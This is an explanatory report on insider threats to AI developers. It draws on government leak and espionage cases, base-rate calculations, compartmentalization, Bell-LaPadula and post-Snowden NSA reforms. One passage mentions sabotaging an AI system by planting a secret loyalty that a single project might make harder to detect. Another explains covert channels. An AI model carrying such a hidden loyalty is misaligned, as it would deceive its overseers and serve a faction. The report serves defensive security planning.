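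The Air Force inspector general held Teixeira alone responsible for the leaks but found that his unit had made them easier. Its members had failed to act properly on at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed*. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, a superior told him in October to stop his "deep dives" into it, and someone saw him reading intelligence again a few months later. The inspector general also found that some members had deliberately not reported their concerns and that the unit had a poor culture of handling secrets (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*), but found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the posts themselves. The Air National Guard disciplined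 15 people, including the wing's commander.

Unit leaders had also made the rule less clear by encouraging technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work. The practice was well meant, but it made a keen airman harder to distinguish from one who was collecting secrets.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Pooled data | Access beyond the job | Administrator privilege | Logs and monitoring | Missed warnings |
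|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Cables and war reports | Cables on unrelated countries | Not needed | No monitoring software in Iraq | Advice against deployment |
| Snowden | Two large classified networks | Colleagues' drives and logins | Yes | Loophole on some workstations | Full drive, visits to old desk |
| Schulte | Code, documents and backups | Backups and old data | Yes, restored after removal | Largely missing | Signs scattered across departments |
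| Teixeira | Top secret intelligence network | Intelligence reports | Not needed | Logs existed, but nobody acted on them in time | At least four incidents |

Each of the four leakers took material from a large collection and could open many files that their job did not require. Administrator privileges mattered in only two of the cases. Restricting administrators alone would not have stopped Manning or Teixeira, because any ordinary user of those networks could have done what they did.

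Activity logs helped the FBI identify Teixeira within days of the documents becoming public, but they had not led anyone to stop him in the preceding months. The CIA could not establish what it had lost from DevLAN because the network's activity logs were missing. Logs help detect leaks only if a person or program checks them against what each employee is supposed to be doing. This is hard when the job involves bulk copying, as Snowden's did.

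The column of warnings needs some caution, because investigators who already know the culprit will find signs in anyone's past. We also don't know from the inquiries how many other people had full drives, personal troubles or too much curiosity and leaked nothing. A large agency that investigated everyone with such a record might have spent most of that effort on loyal staff. The strongest warnings were about specific acts that broke a rule or had no work purpose, such as Teixeira's note-taking after he had been told to stop. A manager can act on those without judging someone's character.

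### How well does the comparison fit AI developers?

DevLAN looks most like an AI company. Its users were software engineers who built valuable tools under time pressure, and Schulte took some of his material from a shared code repository and a shared site for internal documents, both standard at technology firms. Like the cables, an AI developer's code, experiment notes and design documents are each useful on their own, so a thief who gets a tenth of them still has something worth selling. The same is true of the files Ding took from Google and of much training data.

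Model weights differ from documents because even most of a model's file is worth little without the rest. A thief stopped halfway through copying 1.5 terabytes of weights probably has nothing that runs, whereas stopping Manning halfway would still have left WikiLeaks with more than 100,000 cables. Limits on outgoing data therefore have an advantage at AI developers that they lacked in most of the government cases.

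However, large size alone does not protect data from theft. Estimates of how much Schulte stole range from 180 gigabytes, about a ninth of the size of Kimi K3's weights, to 34 terabytes, enough to hold more than twenty copies of them. If the true figure is near the upper estimate, one employee took more data than any leading model's weights are likely to contain, and nobody noticed for a year. The Gold folder is evidence that size does help, but it was also better protected, and the investigators could not separate the two effects.

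Classified networks also have no ordinary connection to the internet. Manning had to copy files onto discs to take them out, and the Pentagon could respond by disabling disc writing on about 88 percent of its SIPRNet machines. An AI developer's staff work online all day and can upload files, as Ding did, so blocking USB drives there still leaves many other ways to take data out.

Government staff go through much more vetting than most employees of AI companies. This vetting did not stop any of these four, and in Snowden's case it was poor. The House Intelligence Committee found that his 2011 reinvestigation never verified his time at the CIA, where he had clashed with supervisors, and had only his mother and his girlfriend as character references. But these four all passed, so their cases don't show how many potential thieves the vetting rejected or deterred.

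An AI developer's risk depends heavily on that unknown number. If one cleared person in 100,000 carried out a large theft in a given year, a network with 500,000 users should expect five thefts a year, while a company with 5,000 staff should expect one every twenty years. If weaker vetting and richer buyers raised the rate to one in 1,000, the same company should expect five a year. Both rates are invented, but they show that a smaller workforce gives a developer some protection, which it could lose if it vetted employees much less carefully or if buyers tried much harder to recruit them.

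The motives differ as well. Manning and Snowden said they wanted the public to know what the government was doing, Schulte had a grudge, and Teixeira apparently wanted to impress his friends. None of them is known to have done it for money, and all four leaks came to light because the leaker published the material or talked about it. A thief who wants to advance a career or build a company, like Ding, has reason to keep quiet, so a commercial theft may stay hidden longer than the months it took to discover these leaks.

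Thieves at AI companies also face lighter punishment than government leakers. Manning was sentenced to 35 years and served about seven before President Obama commuted her sentence. Schulte was sentenced to 40 years and Teixeira to 15, while Ding got less than one. The threat of a long sentence did not deter the three government leakers, but it may well have deterred others with the same access. An AI developer that copied the government's permissions and logs would still lack that threat.

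## Does keeping data and weights in one place raise or lower insider risk?

Keeping model weights in fewer places lowers the chance that an insider gets a copy, provided that fewer people can reach those places too. All four government leakers took material from a store that many colleagues shared, but this doesn't mean that developers should spread weights across more stores. Training data and know-how are different because a developer can divide them, so a thief who reaches one part doesn't automatically get the rest.

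### Copies, people and organizations

People arguing about centralization often conflate how many copies of a file exist, how many people can open it, and how many organizations hold it. The State Department's cables and the CIA's hacking tools each sat on one network, but hundreds of thousands of people could access the cables, while fewer than 200 could access the tools. A developer might keep five copies of its weights in five data centers and have the same dozen engineers manage them all. Meta increased all three numbers when it sent LLaMA to outside researchers.

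Copies of know-how are harder to count than copies of data or weights, because someone who remembers a technique is in effect another copy. Deleting spare documents therefore only helps up to a point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reducing both the number of places where a technique is recorded and the number of people who know all of it.

### Why RAND wants fewer copies of weights

RAND includes centralizing the weights in its second security level (SL2) and calls it "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". A developer can't restrict, log or block access to a copy it has forgotten about. At SL2, RAND still expects that researchers may have copied weights to other servers for convenience, and asks the developer to prevent this or regularly search for copies. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and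 the public service, and no employee can add a location alone. In 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the leading developers were working toward this but hadn't fully achieved it.

Extra copies raise the risk of theft because a thief needs only one. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on ten servers, and each server has a 3 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year. If the servers fail independently, the chance that the developer loses the weights is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, compared with 3 percent for a single server. In practice the ten would probably not be equally secure, and the thief would choose the weakest. RAND makes the same point, noting that even if a system is otherwise well protected, an attacker can take a less secure copy if one exists elsewhere.

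One mistake in a single store can expose everything in it. A stolen administrator password or a badly written permission might open a whole archive of training data, but only a tenth of it if the data were split evenly among ten separate stores. Sabotage can also spread further. If every team trains from the same master dataset, someone who alters it affects every model trained afterward, and without a second copy nobody has a clean version for comparison. A backup provides one, but it is another full copy and needs the same protection as the original.

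These considerations favor keeping few copies of the weights and storing different kinds of training data separately. Each additional copy of the weights gives a thief another chance to steal the whole file, while separating the training data limits what a thief can take from any one store.

### A simple calculation

The number of people with access matters at least as much as the number of copies, and the same arithmetic applies to employees as to servers or outside recipients of a model. Let *p* be the chance that any one person steals or leaks the material in a given year, and *n* the number of people. If they act independently, the chance of at least one breach is:

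1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody knows *p*, the yearly chance that any one person with access causes a breach, for an AI developer. If *p* is assumed to be 1 in 5,000, the chance of a breach within a year is about 33 percent for a store that 2,000 people can reach and about 0.8 percent for one that 40 people can reach. Over ten years, these figures grow to about 98 percent and 8 percent.

Now suppose that all 2,000 people need some access, but the developer splits the material into ten equal compartments with 200 people each. The chance that someone steals something in a year is still 33 percent, because there are as many potential thieves as before. But each compartment has only a 3.9 percent chance of a breach, so the expected share of the material exposed falls from 33 percent to 3.9 percent. In most years with a theft, the developer would lose only a tenth of the material.

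Administrators also need access to run the computers. If 200 of them can reach all ten compartments, 400 people in total can reach each one, and the expected share exposed almost doubles.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Expected share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One store, 2,000 people | 33% | 33% |
| One store, 40 people | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Ten compartments, 200 people in each | 33% | 3.9% |
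| The same ten, plus 200 administrators who can reach all of them | 36% | 7.7% |

The 200 administrators add about as much exposure as the other 2,000 people, because each administrator can open ten compartments instead of one. They also make it possible again to lose everything to one person, with a 3.9 percent chance each year. With 20 administrators instead of 200, the expected share exposed would be 4.3 percent. A developer that divides its research teams but doesn't restrict its administrators therefore remains exposed to insider threats from the administrators, as the NSA found with Snowden.

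### How likely is one person to steal?

All of these results depend on *p*, and the best long-run data on it come from espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), written for a Defense Department research center, covers 209 Americans, including leakers such as Manning and Snowden as well as spies in the usual sense. Sixty-seven of them began spying or leaking in 1990 or later, and 37 of those held a security clearance at the time. That is about 1.4 new cases a year among people with clearances.

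The number of people with clearances varies with the year and the definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives about 4.9 million for October 2012, but many of these people are eligible to see secrets and don't currently see any. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) lists about 2.95 million people with actual access in October 2019. Dividing by either figure gives a yearly rate between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 3.5 million.

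The assumed rate of 1 in 5,000 is at least 400 times the espionage rate. At the espionage rate, a developer that gives 2,000 people access to one store would face a yearly risk of less than 0.1%, and compartments would hardly be worth the effort.

The espionage rate probably understates the risk at an AI developer. Herbig could count only known cases, and some take decades to emerge. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several US agencies, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, but her case didn't become public until 2013. If only one spy in ten were known, the true rate would be roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 350,000. Many people with clearances also see little that a foreign government would pay for, while an AI researcher may work with valuable material every day and has usually gone through much less vetting. Herbig's list also covers only espionage and related offenses, so it wouldn't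 normally include an engineer who takes files to a rival company for a better job.

In a wider count that includes commercial espionage, the Cato Institute identified 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, or about 50 a year. This count can't be converted to a rate per employee, because most of the workforce and many outsiders could have spied on some American company or agency.

The known cases at AI developers very roughly suggest a figure between the two. Suppose, as a guess, that 20,000 people at the leading developers had access to something worth stealing in each year from 2022 to 2026. The three employee cases, two of which are still only allegations, would then make a yearly rate of about 1 in 33,000. A true rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean 20 cases, 17 of which never became public. That is possible, because companies prefer to keep such cases quiet.

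Nevo has used a far higher figure. He told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. He also said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the developers that took security most seriously.

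If the 2 percent is a yearly rate, the same formula gives each company with 200 people a 98 percent chance of a leak every year. Yet nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, so either there have been many secret thefts or the figure is too high. Nevo's number makes more sense as a statement about how well an executive can know 50 people, particularly once a capable intelligence service has set out to recruit one of them.

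The choice of *p* also helps to explain a dispute among the experts RAND interviewed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Here is what a cut from 300 people to 30 would achieve under three rates:

| Yearly chance per person | Chance of a breach with 300 people | Chance of a breach with 30 people |
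|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million, near the known espionage rate | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 50, Nevo's figure read as a yearly rate | 99.8% | 45% |

The cut is most useful in the middle of the range of rates, which is probably where a leading developer is. At the lowest rate it justifies little lost research time, and at the highest it isn't enough. RAND's compromise at SL3 allows 20 people to copy the weights and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 may run their own code on the weights, but only through a system that limits the output.

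### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each person's decision to steal as independent, but insiders recruit one another. Of the people on Herbig's list who began in 1990 or later, 40 percent were recruits rather than volunteers, and family or friends had recruited 40 percent of those recruits. Velazquez helped Cuba most by recruiting a fellow graduate student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. They worked for different agencies, so compartmentalization within either agency would not have kept them apart.

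Recruitment of this kind can make breaches less frequent but larger. Suppose insiders always came in pairs, while their average number stayed the same. Among 2,000 people, the yearly chance of at least one breach would fall from 33 percent to 18 percent, but each pair might open two compartments instead of one. Recruitment does more harm to two-person control. If each person had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming an insider threat in a given year, the chance that both members of a given pair did so that year would be 1 in 25 million. It would be far higher if they were married or one had recruited the other.

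People can also leak after they leave. Of the 209 people in Herbig's study, 62 held no clearance when they began spying, and ten of those relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. Former staff can't memorize a terabyte of weights, so they no longer have access to the weights once the developer closes their accounts. But they can still leak know-how, and the number of former staff who could do so grows with every resignation.

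Compartments also rarely hold equal value. One of the ten might hold 90 percent of what a thief would want, perhaps because it contains the weights, and 1,000 of the 2,000 staff might say they need access to it. That compartment's yearly chance of a breach would then be 18 percent, however carefully the developer divides the remaining 10 percent. The developer would do much better to start with the most valuable compartment and find out how many of those 1,000 people could do their work without it.

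The most serious omission is that *p* may rise with the value of the store. An intelligence service has few recruiters and will presumably send them where one success brings the most. If the names become known, a developer that cuts access from 2,000 people to 40 also gives the service a short list of targets. Still, attackers would have to raise *p*, the chance per person, from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100 to bring the developer's risk back to 33 percent. A determined state might manage that fiftyfold increase, but a criminal group probably couldn't.

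Loyalty protects those 40 people from recruitment less than one might hope. RAND notes that recruiters don't have to say who they work for and can invent a cause that suits the employee. A recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that a leak would slow it down, or convince someone who wants more openness that they are helping a journalist. A recruiter can also ask for a small favor that breaks a rule, and later threaten to report it.

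### Why monitoring mostly flags innocent people

Centralized storage makes monitoring easier, because the developer has one set of logs to watch instead of dozens. But good monitoring may not make up for wide access, because when malicious insiders are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags honest people.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, one of whom is stealing. Its monitoring software has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief and a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each honest employee. On average it flags 30 honest people and 0.9 thieves, so only about 3 percent of those flagged are guilty. If the software runs every month, the security team would have to investigate about 360 false alarms a year, each probably caused by a deadline or an unusual project.

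The team could demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it would then miss more thieves. For half the flagged people to be guilty, with no more thieves missed, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,300. That would be hard because the software monitors researchers who move large files every day.

A second check helps if it depends on different evidence. One check might look for unusual downloads and the other might rely on reports from colleagues. Two programs that read the same logs would tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check were as accurate as the first, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 73 percent of the people flagged by both would be guilty. However, requiring both flags would catch 81 percent of thieves instead of 90 percent.

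Colleagues' reports also have limits. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there is much evidence that some people usually suspect an insider, but his own report gives a lower figure. In almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, colleagues or others noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. In the rest, nobody is known to have noticed anything. The figure also doesn't measure how many innocent employees worry their colleagues, and without that number a manager can't tell how much weight to give a report.

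Reducing access leads to fewer false alarms. If 40 people can reach the weights and the software watches only them, it will wrongly flag someone only about once in every two or three monthly runs. The security team can then investigate each case properly, and perhaps discreetly enough not to ruin an honest person's reputation. However, a flagged person is no more likely to be guilty than when the software watched the whole company, because the share of thieves among the 40 is presumably no higher.

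### One national project or several companies?

Some proposals would go much further and merge the leading American or Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters often cite security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note by the researchers Hadshar and Davidson, examines whether a merger would make weights harder to steal.

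They thought a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and it would probably work closely enough with the US government to get its best protection. That protection matters because RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

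However, a single project would be a more attractive target. Other states might attack it harder and earlier, before its defenses were ready. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, although the authors admit they aren't experts on whether this would work. They also note that some kinds of exposure grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones.

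Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would try harder, so the net effect was unclear. They thought merging projects into one was more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has more resources than most attackers and would have a stronger motive to steal after a merger.

If five companies with similar models each let 400 people reach their weights, a thief who would be happy with any of the models has 2,000 potential accomplices. At a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 per person, the breach formula gives a 33 percent chance that at least one model leaks in a year. If the companies merge and all 2,000 people get access to the joint model, the chance is still 33 percent. If only 400 people get access, it falls to 7.7 percent. The benefit comes from removing duplicate jobs, which a merger permits but doesn't guarantee.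 Attackers could cancel this benefit by raising the chance per person fivefold, which seems much more feasible than the fiftyfold increase needed against the 40-person store.

Know-how strengthens the case for separate companies. Rivals have a commercial reason to hide their methods from one another, so a spy at one company learns only part of the industry's know-how. A single project would benefit from having its best people pool what they know, and a spy among them could learn much more. The separation is far from perfect, since researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, but companies maintain it without a security office requiring it.

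Hadshar and Davidson count access to the highest levels of government security as an advantage. It probably does help against foreign hackers, but the evidence that it helps against insiders is weaker, because the NSA and the CIA have both lost large amounts of secret material to their own staff or contractors.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses a more ambitious version, in which several countries build AGI together. Such a project would presumably have to employ people from all of them, so each government could nominate its own staff and might not need to plant anyone secretly.

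Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a single Western project would be a net harm, mainly because it would put a great deal of power in few hands, with no competitor able and eager to expose wrongdoing. They suggest that in a single project it would probably also be easier to sabotage an AI system by giving it a secret loyalty, so that it served one person or group while appearing to serve everyone, because fewer independent experts would be in a position to notice. Outside inspectors could look for such tampering, but they would probably need access to the weights and training records, and each inspector would be one more person who could leak them.

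## How do classified programs divide information, and has it stopped spies?

Splitting material into compartments reduces the expected loss only if people with access to one compartment can't get into the others. The United States government has divided its most sensitive secrets this way since the Second World War. Several people who spied from inside the system later confessed or left evidence that investigators could trace, so their cases allow a rough test of the method.

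### Clearance and need-to-know

American officials sort classified information into three levels by the harm they would expect from a leak. Leaking Confidential information could damage national security, leaking Secret information could damage it seriously, and leaking Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level.

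*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how someone gets a clearance. A government agency has to sponsor the application. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the agency checks it against financial, citizenship and police databases. An investigator may then interview the applicant and people who know them, and an official called an adjudicator weighs the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. The government used to repeat the investigation every five to ten years, but it now runs automated checks on everyone it has vetted, looking for things like foreign travel, suspicious payments and arrests.

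All this establishes only that a person is trustworthy enough. Walsh and colleagues explain that people get access only if they are eligible for a clearance, the agency grants it, and they have a confirmed need to know the specific information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle anyone to read every Top Secret document.

Need-to-know is the easiest of these conditions to neglect. To check it properly, someone has to judge each request, which is slow on a shared network. The Pentagon in effect skipped this check when it let nearly everyone on SIPRNet open the State Department's cables.

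### Compartments and special access programs

For some secrets, officials decide in advance who needs to know. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that could reveal how an agency obtained it. People with a Top Secret clearance need separate permission to enter each SCI control system, which may contain compartments and subcompartments. For example, the SI control system covers intercepted communications, and its Gamma compartment covers the most sensitive of them. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance and SI access still can't read a Gamma report without permission for that compartment.

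Special access programs do a similar job, mostly for weapons and military operations. A 2009 executive order allows only a few senior officials, such as the secretary of defense, to create one, and only after finding that the threat is exceptional and that ordinary classification isn't enough. The government admits that some of these programs exist and conceals others. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not confirm its existence until November 1988.

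A compartment usually has a codeword, which is sometimes itself secret. Officials print the codeword at the top of each page beside the classification level. During the Second World War, "Ultra" marked intelligence from decoded enemy messages. A good codeword is unrelated to the subject, so a guard can check whether a visitor has access to "Maple" without learning what Maple is.

Each program also keeps an access list. A manager nominates a person and explains what they would contribute, and the official responsible for the program approves or refuses. Some programs limit the number of places, so one person has to leave before another can join. The list makes the need-to-know rule much harder to bypass, because anyone not on it has no access, whatever their rank.

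A security officer then briefs the newcomer, or "reads them in", explaining what the program protects and what its members may say to outsiders. The newcomer signs an agreement to keep the secret. When the job ends, the officer reads the person out and removes them from the list, which ends their access that day. The person also signs a reminder that they must keep what they learned secret for life.

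People handle compartmented material in secure rooms. The standard type is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which has controlled doors, alarms and walls that muffle sound, and everyone leaves their phone outside. These measures protect against outsiders and hidden microphones, but they do less to stop someone authorized to be in the room from carrying paper out, as Teixeira did.

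### The Bell-LaPadula rules

Paper documents are fairly easy to keep separate in safes, but by the 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. In 1973, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a nonprofit research company, wrote a mathematical model for controlling access on such a computer. Designers of secure computers still use its two main rules.

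Every file has a label, made up of a level and a set of compartments. Every running program has one too, which cannot exceed the clearance of the person using it. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. In symbols, (*L*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *C*₂) when:

*L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂

The first rule, "no reading up," lets a program read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. The second, "no writing down," lets a program write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

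Suppose an aircraft project uses two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two compartments, Radar and Engine. A file may belong to neither compartment, to one of them, or to both, so there are eight possible labels. An engineer logs in with the label Top Secret, Radar:

| File's label | Can the engineer read it? | Can the engineer write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, no compartment | Yes | No |
| Secret, Radar | Yes | No |
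| Secret, Engine | No | No |
| Secret, Radar and Engine | No | No |
| Top Secret, no compartment | Yes | No |
| Top Secret, Radar | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret, Engine | No | No |
| Top Secret, Radar and Engine | No | Yes |

The engineer has a higher level than the Secret Engine file requires but still can't open it, because no level makes up for a missing compartment. In the last row, the engineer can add to a file that covers both compartments but can't read it.

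The ban on writing down guards mainly against malicious software, since the engineer is already trusted to keep secrets. If the engineer runs a program that contains hidden malicious code, the code can read whatever the engineer can read. The first rule would not prevent it from copying a Top Secret radar file into a Secret file that a spy can open, but the second rule does. To write an ordinary Secret memo, the engineer logs in again with a lower label and can't open the radar files until that session ends.

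### What the rules leave out

The two rules apply to files on a computer, so they don't stop an engineer who has permission to read a radar file from describing it to someone in conversation.

The two rules also don't restrict how labels are assigned or changed. An agency could put 5,000 people in the Radar compartment without breaking either rule. John McLean, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, illustrated the problem in the 1980s with an imaginary computer called System Z. When anyone asks for a file, System Z lowers every label to the bottom level and hands the file over. It follows both rules but keeps nothing secret. Any real system therefore also needs rules about who can change a label.

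Exceptions are hard to avoid. An intelligence officer may have to turn a Top Secret report into a Secret summary for troops, and an administrator may have to back up every file on the machine. Designers therefore exempt some "trusted" programs and people from the ban on writing down, or moving information to a lower classification. Security then depends on those programs and people, and Snowden's job as an administrator involved one of the broadest exemptions.

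Programs can also pass information without writing to a file. One program might keep the processor busy for a moment to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0, while another with a lower label measures the delays. Engineers call this a covert channel. Covert channels are usually slow, but they can still leak small secrets quickly. At ten bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under half a minute, while a terabyte would take about 25,000 years.

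The rules protect secrecy but don't prevent tampering. In the example, someone with the label Secret, Radar could damage the Top Secret Radar file by writing to it, even though they aren't allowed to read it. Many systems therefore permit writing only when the two labels match exactly. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed a model that ranks files by reliability and reverses the rules. A program can't write to files more reliable than itself or read files that are less reliable. An AI developer that trained a model on unchecked web text would break Biba's rules, which suggests how hard they are to apply strictly.

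### Groves and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the most famous case of compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of it in September 1942, later called the practice "the very heart of security". He wanted each person to know only what their job required.

Groves divided the work by place as well as by task. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what it was for. Many of the young women who ran the separation machines at Oak Ridge kept needles on dials within a set range, and learned only after Hiroshima that they had been enriching uranium.

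At Los Alamos, however, the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that the people designing the bomb had to be able to discuss it with one another. Scientists with a white badge could attend a weekly colloquium, where speakers described progress and problems across the whole laboratory. Groves disliked the arrangement but accepted it, partly because he could isolate the whole laboratory, in effect making it one large compartment. It stood on a remote mesa behind fences, the Army censored the mail, and staff needed permission to travel.

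Klaus Fuchs was already a Soviet spy when he came to America with a group of British scientists. He was a German-born physicist and communist who had settled in Britain, and he began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. Groves relied on the British government's assurance that he was safe. Fuchs first worked in New York on the theory of gaseous diffusion, a uranium enrichment process, and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. There he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In 1945 he gave his Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb, including its dimensions and materials.

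Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist, was 18 when he joined Los Alamos in early 1944. He approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York that October because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. He worked on implosion experiments and also described the method to the Soviets. Neither man appears to have known that the other was spying. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false designs, and they could check the two accounts against each other.

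Fuchs spied first from inside a narrow compartment and then in an open laboratory, so his case offers an unusual chance to see what compartments do. In New York, he passed on mostly information about gaseous diffusion. By his own account, he grasped the importance of plutonium only after he reached Los Alamos, and he passed on the bomb design within months. The comparison is imperfect because the design advanced a great deal over the same period, but it still suggests that Groves's compartments limited what a well-placed spy could give away.

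It is much less clear that stricter divisions inside Los Alamos would have kept the design secret. Fuchs helped to develop implosion, so he would have needed to know about it under any rule, and Hall needed to understand much of it for his experiments. A ban on the colloquium might have kept other matters from them, such as early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and might have made their descriptions less complete. Stricter divisions might have done more against a third spy at the laboratory, David Greenglass, an Army machinist who made parts for the explosive system. He pieced together some of what he told the Soviet Union from colleagues' talk.

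Not all the spies were at Los Alamos. George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge and then at a site in Dayton, Ohio, that made a component of the bomb's trigger. Groves's system kept the workers who watched the dials ignorant, but Koval was a radiation safety officer, and his job required him to enter many buildings whose workers could not visit one another.

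The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the design closely followed the American one. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, though their physicists could have built a bomb without it and the uranium supply also limited their pace. American security officers caught neither Fuchs nor Hall during the war. Codebreakers later read Soviet telegrams that pointed to both men. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in a British prison. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, apparently because the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read the telegrams.

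### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

By the 1980s the American system had far more rules than Groves's, but it still had jobs that, like Koval's, came with broad access. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen both worked in counterintelligence, which tries to catch foreign spies. A counterintelligence officer needs access to many operations to notice when one has gone wrong.

In 1985 Ames was a counterintelligence chief in the CIA division that ran agents in the Soviet Union. That April he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington for $50,000, and in June he handed over the names of nearly all the important Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. The Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. Each case had its own codeword and restricted file, but Ames was authorized to open almost all of them.

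The CIA saw within months that its sources were disappearing, but it took almost nine years to arrest Ames. He passed two polygraph tests in that time and bought a house for $540,000 in cash. His later move to a unit that dealt with drug trafficking did not end his access to other secrets. When the FBI searched his office in 1993, it found more than 100 classified documents, most of them unrelated to narcotics.

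Compartments did help to catch him, although slowly. In 1991 investigators listed the 198 CIA employees, including him, who had had access to the betrayed cases. They could then compare the finances and movements of those people instead of the whole agency. If fewer people had been able to see the files, the list would have been shorter and the search presumably quicker. The length of the list suggests that the CIA applied need-to-know loosely, even to some of its most dangerous secrets.

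The CIA also tightened access after the losses of 1985. A few officers began to handle new Soviet sources from a separate "back room" and kept most reports about them off the normal cable system. The new sources reportedly survived, which is encouraging, but Ames had left the division by then and could no longer read about them, so they might have been safe under the old arrangements too.

Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow in three periods between 1979 and his arrest in 2001. Some of his access came from jobs that sound harmless. In the early 1980s he worked in a unit that prepared the budget for the FBI's intelligence work, where staff had to know about secret operations to justify spending on them. A later post on a team that analyzed Soviet intelligence gave him a similarly broad view. He told Moscow about a tunnel that the FBI and the NSA had dug beneath the Soviet embassy,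 and about plans for keeping the government running in a nuclear war.

He also searched the FBI's computerized case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him, and nobody noticed. Agents could restrict sensitive cases in that system but often did not. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test. It identified him only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer several million dollars for part of Moscow's file on him, which included a recording of his voice.

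Two of the men the Soviet Union executed were its own intelligence officers in Washington, whom both Ames and Hanssen had betrayed. The CIA and the FBI each held the officers' names. Dividing secrets between two agencies gives little protection if both keep a copy.

These cases show that administrators aren't the only people who can reach across compartments. Any divided organization also needs people to check its safety, pay its bills and look for spies. A developer that drew up an access list for each project could easily forget to check whether the same person, such as an accountant, was on many of them. The cases don't show that compartments fail in general, because Hanssen and Ames did most of their damage with material that their employers had chosen to let them see.

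### The NSA's reforms after Snowden

Snowden's job as a systems administrator also gave him access to information across compartments. His leak led the NSA to promise changes to limit that kind of access, and outside auditors later checked some of them.

In July 2013 the NSA director, Keith Alexander, announced a "two-man rule" that would require two administrators to work together to access key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a report that Alexander had about 15,000 sites to fix and that server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. The Navy had taken a similar step with encryption keys after it discovered in 1985 that John Walker, a warrant officer, had been selling them to the Soviet Union for years.

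In August Alexander went further and said the NSA would cut its roughly 1,000 systems administrators by about 90 percent, with machines taking over much of their work. The Washington Times (2013) quoted him as saying the agency had put people in the position of "doing what machines are probably better at doing".

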